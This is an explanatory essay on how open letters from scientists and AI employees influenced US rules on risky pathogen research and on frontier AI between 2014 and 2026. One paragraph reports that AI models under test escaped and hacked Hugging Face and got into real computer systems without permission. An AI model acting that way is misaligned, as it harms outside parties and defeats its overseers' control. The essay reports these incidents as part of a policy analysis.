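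Supporters and critics also disagreed about the benefits of the experiments. Supporters said the experiments helped health agencies identify which natural viruses to worry about and choose vaccines to stockpile. Critics answered that a virus in nature might become contagious through different changes from those seen in the lab, and that surveillance was too slow and patchy to make much use of the information. Neither claim was easy to test without a pandemic.

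On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The halt would last while the government assessed risks and benefits. It affected about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half.

The White House gave the recent accidents as its reason for the pause, and they probably explain the timing, since Lipsitch and others had been making the same case since 2012 without getting a halt. But none of the three accidents involved gain-of-function research. On their own, they would have justified better inventories and stricter procedures for inactivating samples, which the government did order that summer. Someone had to connect a contaminated influenza sample with experiments in other laboratories, and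 the Cambridge statement did so publicly three months before the pause.

The pause also resembles the request in form: a halt, an assessment of risks and benefits during it, and then a decision. No known document shows an official copying the statement, and other White House advisers could have proposed the same sequence. Most likely, the accidents made officials want to act, and they learned what to act on from the scientists' campaign. Either the accidents or the campaign alone would probably have led to a weaker response.

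### The review that reviewed almost nothing

The Cambridge Working Group got the assessment it had asked for, a study by consultants that ran to more than a thousand pages. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the health department lifted the pause and set up a committee to review proposals for research that might create a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen.

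Over the next five years that committee reviewed only three or four projects. NIH, which paid for most of the research, decided which proposals to send it. The government did not name the reviewers or publish their reasoning. In early 2019 the public learned from journalists that the government had approved two influenza projects of the kind that had started the dispute. Critics now had an example to support Chargaff's old objection to NIH's double role.

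A supporter of the system could reply that the committee saw few projects because few were dangerous enough, as the advisory board had predicted. Without published decisions, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. *High Risk Research* (January 2026), by the government's own auditors at the Government Accountability Office, credited the research with advancing knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but still asked the health department to tell the public more about how it assesses risk.

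### COVID-19 and the people officials listened to

COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, where a laboratory studied bat coronaviruses, and NIH funded some of that work. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident, and US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, but the possibility of an accident was enough to change the politics of pathogen research.

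During the 2014 pause, an informal NIH committee decided that the Wuhan experiments did not meet the definition of the research the pause covered, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against such research. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying. They disagreed partly because Fauci used the government's narrow definition of the term and Paul used the broad everyday meaning, under which giving a virus any new ability would count.

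Until 2020, NIH officials, influenza researchers and members of the advisory board had the most influence over the rules. The pandemic gave their critics a much larger audience. Ebright, a founder of the Cambridge Working Group, testified at a Senate hearing on gain-of-function research in August 2022. In 2023 the advisory board itself recommended reviewing a wider range of pathogens and experiments than the 2017 framework covered.

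The White House issued a new policy on risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed it to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies, which had used viruses only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The policy merged the rules on dual-use research with those on potential pandemic pathogens and sent more experiments to special review, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal.

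People on both sides approved of the policy. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), marking it down because the government would still tell the public little about the projects it evaluated. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins specialist who had warned against impeding useful research, was also largely optimistic. That July, Lipsitch, Inglesby and Anita Cicero publicly backed the policy in an essay summarised in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024). This was the closest the dispute had come to a settlement. In January 2025 NIH published a notice on how it would carry out the policy. In *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, West and Bohn (2025) explained the notice to university administrators, who had until May 6 to prepare.

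### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied to the affected research in the meantime.

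Before issuing the order, the administration had already adopted the view that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and in April it had turned the government's main COVID-19 website into a page arguing for that view. No new letter from scientists prompted the order. Lipsitch gave it cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could curtail useful, low-risk studies. The critics of 2014 had proposed a halt, but they no longer controlled how officials used the idea.

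NIH then reviewed its grants and paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics of the pauses thought it was an odd disease to single out. The agency also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to making a pathogen stronger.

Congress could have settled the rules by statute. The GAO report lists a February 2025 bill to cut off grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function research, and two March bills to create an independent board that would have to approve high-risk projects. Paul and Gary Peters, who are from different parties, sponsored one of the bills, the Risky Research Review Act. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* argued for such a board because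 it would take the final decision away from NIH. None of these bills had become law when the replacement policy came out, more than ten months late.

### The policy of July 2026

The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on July 20 bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research meets two conditions. First, it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct agent. Second, it could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

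The seven outcomes nearly match those in the 2012 policy, which drew on the Fink report's list. Under the 2012 policy, a listed experiment needed only a review, and only if it involved one of 15 agents. Now it can lose all federal funding, whatever the agent. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition on such work.

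A scientist applying for a grant must state in writing whether the project could meet the definition. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. The board is less powerful than the one in the March 2025 bills, because the funding agencies set it up and still make the decision.

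The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard". Lipsitch thought the policy could be carried out in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The text supports him, because a footnote directs reviewers to weigh a project's possible medical benefits against its possible harm, so whether the ban covers an experiment depends on a forecast of both. Lipsitch and Fouchier once made forecasts of this kind that differed by a factor of many millions.

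Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, now told reporters that the government intended to discourage all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the banned categories were so broad that they would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. That would reduce accidents, but it does not answer critics who think some experiments are too dangerous for any facility. Still, people who had argued against each other for a decade now agreed that the rule was too vague, and the government had adopted it anyway. Haas expected politics to prevail when experts were divided, but in this case it prevailed even after they had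 reached a compromise.

Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to tell universities how to comply, although another passage of the policy allows them 180. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still included no such guidance from NIH. The projects NIH had flagged remained paused, some for well over a year.

The 2012 review policy was a binding rule that lasted by the ten-year standard used here, since agencies still relied on it in the spring of 2025. The 2014 pause, which stopped experiments, lasted three years. The 2012 policy may have lasted because it was mild and placed little burden on researchers. But it covered only 15 agents, none of them a bat coronavirus, so it missed much of what critics worried about.

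Even the older rules are now open to revision. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar with a policy on all biological hazards. It also proposes to cut the paperwork for low-risk work. Unlike the ban, the proposal followed months of public listening sessions.

None of this reaches most privately funded laboratories. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on research without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, as Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted. The 2026 policy concedes that stopping such work altogether would take a new statute. Rules on buying synthetic DNA have the same gap. The polio experiment showed in 2002 why those sales might matter, yet the newest screening policy covers only federally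 funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

An American funding rule also cannot stop experiments abroad that other governments pay for. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) introduces an analysis by Nishant Sirohi, who regards the continuing scrutiny of Fauci as politically motivated and a distraction from the lack of international oversight. That November, countries were negotiating a pathogen-sharing system at the World Health Organization but had not yet worked out any language on biosecurity.

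### Mirror life

In December 2024 nearly 40 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of life's molecules can exist in a left- or right-handed form, and living things on Earth consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise the usual shapes, so they might fail to stop it. The scientists published an article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, and ZME Science quotes their conclusion that mirror organisms "should not be created", even with built-in safeguards.

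The signatories included Nobel laureates and the genome scientist Craig Venter. The most telling name was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up the year before, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. "We have time for the conversation," she said. Some of the people best placed to build mirror life were asking everyone not to, whereas in the influenza dispute the people who could make the pathogens had defended making them.

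They also asked laboratories and companies to give up very little. No laboratory had a mirror organism to destroy, and no company was selling a product made from one. The scientists did not ask for limits on useful work with mirror-image molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make good medicines. ORF Middle East treats the distinction between those molecules and self-copying organisms as crucial for policy. The influenza researchers could not make a comparable distinction, because the dangerous virus was itself the object of study.

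The United States acted 19 months after the warning. A footnote in its July 2026 policy adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the research it will not fund. Neither the 2024 policy nor the 2025 order had mentioned them. The warning probably led to the footnote, since few people outside the field had heard of mirror life before then, and there had been no accident or public outcry. However, the administration was already drafting a ban for other reasons, so the scientists needed only an added line, not a new policy. Without COVID-19, that ban might not have been drafted.

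International bodies have only made recommendations. UNESCO's bioethics committee was already planning a report on synthetic biology, and the UNESCO concept note lists precaution and the protection of future generations among its themes. In 2025 the committee made a nonbinding recommendation for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. A brief from the United Nations University calls for international guardrails well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

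Scientists disagree about whether a ban is needed yet, 虎嗅网 reports, and no government has passed a law against the research. The American rule, like earlier ones, is a condition on grants, and the White House science office must review it at least every four years.

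## What did AI researchers' and employees' letters achieve before the summer of 2026?

US officials could restrict biologists through their research grants, but investors and customers pay for most of the work at frontier AI companies. An AI employee who wanted limits on that work had to persuade either an employer, who might later withdraw a promise, or a legislature that the employer was also lobbying. Between 2018 and the spring of 2026, employees and researchers tried both, and finally turned to a court. They won a pledge from Google that lasted almost seven years. California passed a law containing part of what they had supported, though there is little evidence that their support helped.

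| Letter | Signatories | Addressee | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, April 2018 | More than 3,000 Google employees | Google's chief executive | Drop a Pentagon drone contract and never build technology for warfare | Voluntary commitment, abandoned in 2025 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people eventually, including AI researchers | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Discussed |
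| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | None named | Treat the risk as a global priority | Discussed |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | AI companies | Let staff raise concerns without retaliation | Discussed |
| SB 1047 statement, September 2024 | About 120 current and former employees of leading companies | California's governor, in effect | Enact the bill | Discussed; vetoed |
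| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Almost 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees | Their employers | Refuse the Pentagon two uses of AI | Disputed |
| Court brief, March 2026 | 37 people working on AI | A federal court | Rule for Anthropic against the Pentagon | Binding order, partly undercut by another court |

### Google's pledge on weapons

The Maven petitioners wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its Maven contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms. The protest set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). But *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the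 drone work.

Some employees soon doubted Google's AI principles. In August 2018 as many as 1,400 signed a letter about Dragonfly, a plan for a censored Chinese search engine they had learned of from the news. Google had pursued the plan in secret with the principles already in place, and the employees said this showed that "the Principles alone are not enough", according to Fortune (2018). In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance, citing global competition over AI, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.

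### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the pause letter in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. They included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but few people from the companies training the largest models. Unlike the biologists of 1974, most signers were asking other people to stop. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

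The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the extinction statement in May. Its single sentence ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. The statement made no specific request, which made it easier for them to sign but also allowed governments to agree with it without doing anything.

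Governments did act over the next six months. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July. On October 30 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

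The statement is more likely to have influenced the summit than to have influenced the order. The day after it came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said publicly that his government was looking at the issue very carefully, and he announced the summit about a week later. However, he had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement, so he may have got the idea from private conversations. In Washington, Vice President Kamala Harris had already called in AI executives at the start of May. The order's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and on a threshold of computing power, and the one-sentence statement mentioned neither. The statement probably made it more respectable for officials to talk about extreme risks, but other people worked out what to do about them.

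The order was binding, but President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### The "right to warn"

The thirteen employees who published the June 2024 letter said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about their companies. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). They wanted employers to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to set up an anonymous route to boards and regulators, and to promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

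OpenAI had already made its main concession in May. After journalists revealed that departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company, it released most former employees from those terms. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for calling the company reckless but offering few details. The criticism was fair, although people who think a contract forbids them to speak have reason to withhold details. A clause in California's 2025 act, described below, later gave such people some legal protection.

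### Employees against employers in California

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was more specific than anything in the letters of 2023. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state attorney general could have sued them if a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it.

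Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill on September 9, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or help them attack critical infrastructure. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these dangers and take reasonable precautions. The signatories included Hinton and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI until he resigned in May.

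Employees had most to add on feasibility, because several of their employers were telling the governor the opposite. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) noted that Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic's position was less clear. The company had helped to weaken the bill's penalties, and Fortune (2024) reported that it declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters of the bill, counted Anthropic as an ally. Both descriptions have some basis, since Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

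Business groups lobbied for a veto. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and would impose "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco Mayor London Breed also opposed the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

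Newsom did not mention the employees in the message, and he disputed the premise of their statement, that the most powerful models were the ones to worry about. He also did not address liability or shutdowns, which the Chamber had put near the top of its letter, so it is hard to show from the message that either side's arguments decided the matter. He wrote at some length about California's 32 leading AI companies and the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. The companies' opposition probably influenced him more than the statement from 120 of their staff, but that is an inference from his interests, not something he admitted.

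### How a narrower law passed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would consult a group of experts. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended that the state collect reports of serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and make developers disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, and in July he added requirements that closely followed those recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

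| Issue | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
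| Enforcement | Lawsuits over harm or an imminent threat, with penalties tied to a model's training cost | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The new law, SB 53, still used computing power to decide which models it covered, and it put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's main stated objection a year earlier had been the focus on large developers, but he accepted that focus in a law that mostly required disclosure. This suggests that the burden on companies had mattered more in 2024 than he said. The leading companies had also begun to publish safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 largely required them to continue. Anthropic endorsed it before the final votes.

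The employees' statement shows little influence by the tests used here. Newsom very likely knew of it, but he vetoed SB 1047. The documents connect his second decision to the experts' report, which his office cited when it announced the law. The employees' influence is also hard to separate from that of the bill's other supporters. More than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and several start-ups also supported it, and over 4,000 people telephoned the governor's office, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

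The fight over SB 1047 arguably made it awkward for Newsom to do nothing afterwards. He promised in his veto message to keep working on the problem and wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. The employees deserve some credit for that, along with a large coalition. SB 53, a binding rule that took effect in January 2026, would probably have passed without their statement.

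Former employees had better luck with another Californian official. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to the state's attorney general in April 2025. They wanted him to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring from ending its nonprofit parent's control. Less than two weeks later OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, citing talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware as one reason. Those officials were already investigating, and Musk was suing over the same plan, so the letter was only one source of pressure. But it was addressed to an official who could grant its request under existing law.

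### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 employees took up a problem left over from Maven: the Pentagon could take its business to another company. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since November 2024. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that operate without human control. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop the exceptions, according to the court opinion reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He also suggested that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the exceptions.

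Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to split the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). They proposed that both companies refuse together. The signers addressed their own executives, unlike the employees who wrote to the US government that July.

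The letter had a little over 200 signatures on the evening before the deadline, and more than 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* covered it. By February 28, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the total later approached 1,000. The number grew quickly but was a small share of the workforce, since Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had separately written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits.

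For about a day, the letter seemed to work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on the evening of February 26 that he shared Anthropic's two limits. But Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported that he also wanted his own deal for classified work. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

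Whether OpenAI gave in depends on which safeguards one considers effective. Altman had proposed to keep the models in the cloud, where they could not run inside an autonomous weapon, and to have OpenAI researchers with security clearances track how the military used them. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Nolan wrote that OpenAI had seemingly agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected. A few days later Altman conceded that the company had rushed, and announced extra wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The employees' letter and an angry public reaction may have contributed to that change, but the letter did not produce the joint refusal its signers wanted. Even a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with xAI, which had accepted its terms, although officials did not consider xAI's model a full replacement for Claude.

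Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She said the two limits "deserved more deliberation than they got".

### A brief that a judge used

Anthropic sued on March 9. Within hours, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, asked to file an amicus brief, an argument to a court from people who are not parties to the case. They acted in a personal capacity, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026). They told the court that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI and discourage experts from debating its risks. The case was narrower than the open letter because a judge could rule for Anthropic without deciding whether the military should have autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin said she would not decide that question.

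Lin blocked the government's measures later in March, but her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She cited the employees' brief three times. She used it as evidence that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology, and again when she weighed the harm to the public.

No other letter in this section is so clearly reflected in an official decision, but the brief probably did not change the outcome. To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and the government did not dispute that. The two sides disagreed about why officials had acted, and Lin relied on the officials' own words to decide. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and officials had complained in an internal Pentagon memorandum of its "hostile manner through the press". The employees'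 brief helped more on the public interest, though Lin also cited military leaders and a group representing small software developers.

In her final decision in August, Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But the Pentagon had also designated the company a supply chain risk under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), though Lin had found no real basis for that fear.

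The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

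## What followed the AI employees' warnings of July to December 2026?

On July 28, 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies jointly signed a letter asking the US government to help create ways of pacing AI research. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with posts that drew more than 100 million views. By December 5, the White House had a voluntary accord and a new task force, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their own work, and members of Congress had drafted the strictest federal AI bills so far, but Congress had passed none of them. The warnings led politicians who had rarely discussed extreme risks to discuss them, but most of what followed also had other causes, and some of it had started before the letter.

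| Date in 2026 | Event | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|
| Week of July 20 | OpenAI discloses that its models breached the company Hugging Face during a test | Incident |
| By July 23 | Two members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act | Discussed |
| July 28 | AI employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Warning |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary commitment |
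| September 8 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Warning |
| September 14 | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | None |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until October 1 | Voluntary commitment |
| September 29 | AI companies join a voluntary accord at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Discussed |
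| November 19 | Three House members publish an outline of AI safety legislation | Discussed |
| November 30 | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model | Voluntary commitment |
| Early December | The task force gives developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors | Depends on enforcement |

### A breach, a bill and a letter

In the week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic announced that its models had also got into real computer systems without permission. The two announcements came about a week apart, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. Earlier letters had described what AI might do one day, but lawmakers could now point to actual incidents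 that the companies responsible had admitted.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act by July 23. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill came out several days before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The Hugging Face disclosure probably didn't cause it either, because the sponsors would have needed more than a few days to write the bill.

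*Pacing the Frontier* argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. Because competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan noted, they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet.

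By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fortune. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's AI chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in an interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

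Staff had earlier asked California to enact SB 1047, a bill that several of their employers opposed. This time the employers mostly agreed with the signers, which removed the most obvious source of resistance. But the request put no limit on the companies, so they gave up little by agreeing.

The administration did lead an international effort on AI soon afterwards, but in roughly the opposite direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early September the administration won unanimous support from the Group of 20 countries for guidelines that favoured lighter regulation. President Trump deflected questions about safety that week and stressed the need to lead China in AI.

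### Coxon's resignation

Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of Tuesday, September 8, Pacific time, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The Associated Press also dated them to Tuesday. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dated them to Monday, which looks like a mistake.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

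Coxon's warning was a forecast, not a report of misconduct. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview from the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would eventually make a company cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He had also worked at Anthropic for only four months, so the value of his warning depended on whether people who knew the company better would agree with it.

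Several Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon's account while still working at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also a researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

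None of these opinions was new. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. The change was that a company's own safety staff confirmed a former colleague's accusations within hours. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit prompted people who had stayed to use their voice.

In a mild response, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and pointed to its safety testing, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei went further and said he agreed with Coxon on more points than he disputed, according to paddo, but the plan he then released had Anthropic continuing to build AI.

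Coxon had evidently prepared the announcement. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reported that The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive alongside his posts, so the newspaper must have had the story in advance. That helps explain how fast the news spread, but has no bearing on whether he was right. Coxon said the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". He also told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though he had accused OpenAI as well.

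### What lawmakers did with it

Members of Congress responded within two days. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported a broader reaction than earlier statements by AI staff had drawn, including from lawmakers who do not often press for AI rules. Most of those who responded were Democrats. The Republicans included Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted the House, which was away that week, to hold a special session on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

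So the warning reached decision-makers, who acknowledged it. There is no comparable evidence for the Szilard petition. But Coxon had not asked them for anything in particular. Fortune (2026) noted that his main appeal was to other AI researchers, whom he urged to "call for different conditions". Each politician therefore supplied their own proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development and arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16. Cruz pointed to a bill he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

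Work on that bill began before the resignation. Thune told Reuters in late July, when the letter was at most a few days old, that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while". Neither warning can therefore explain why the bill existed. They could at most have sped it up or made it stricter.

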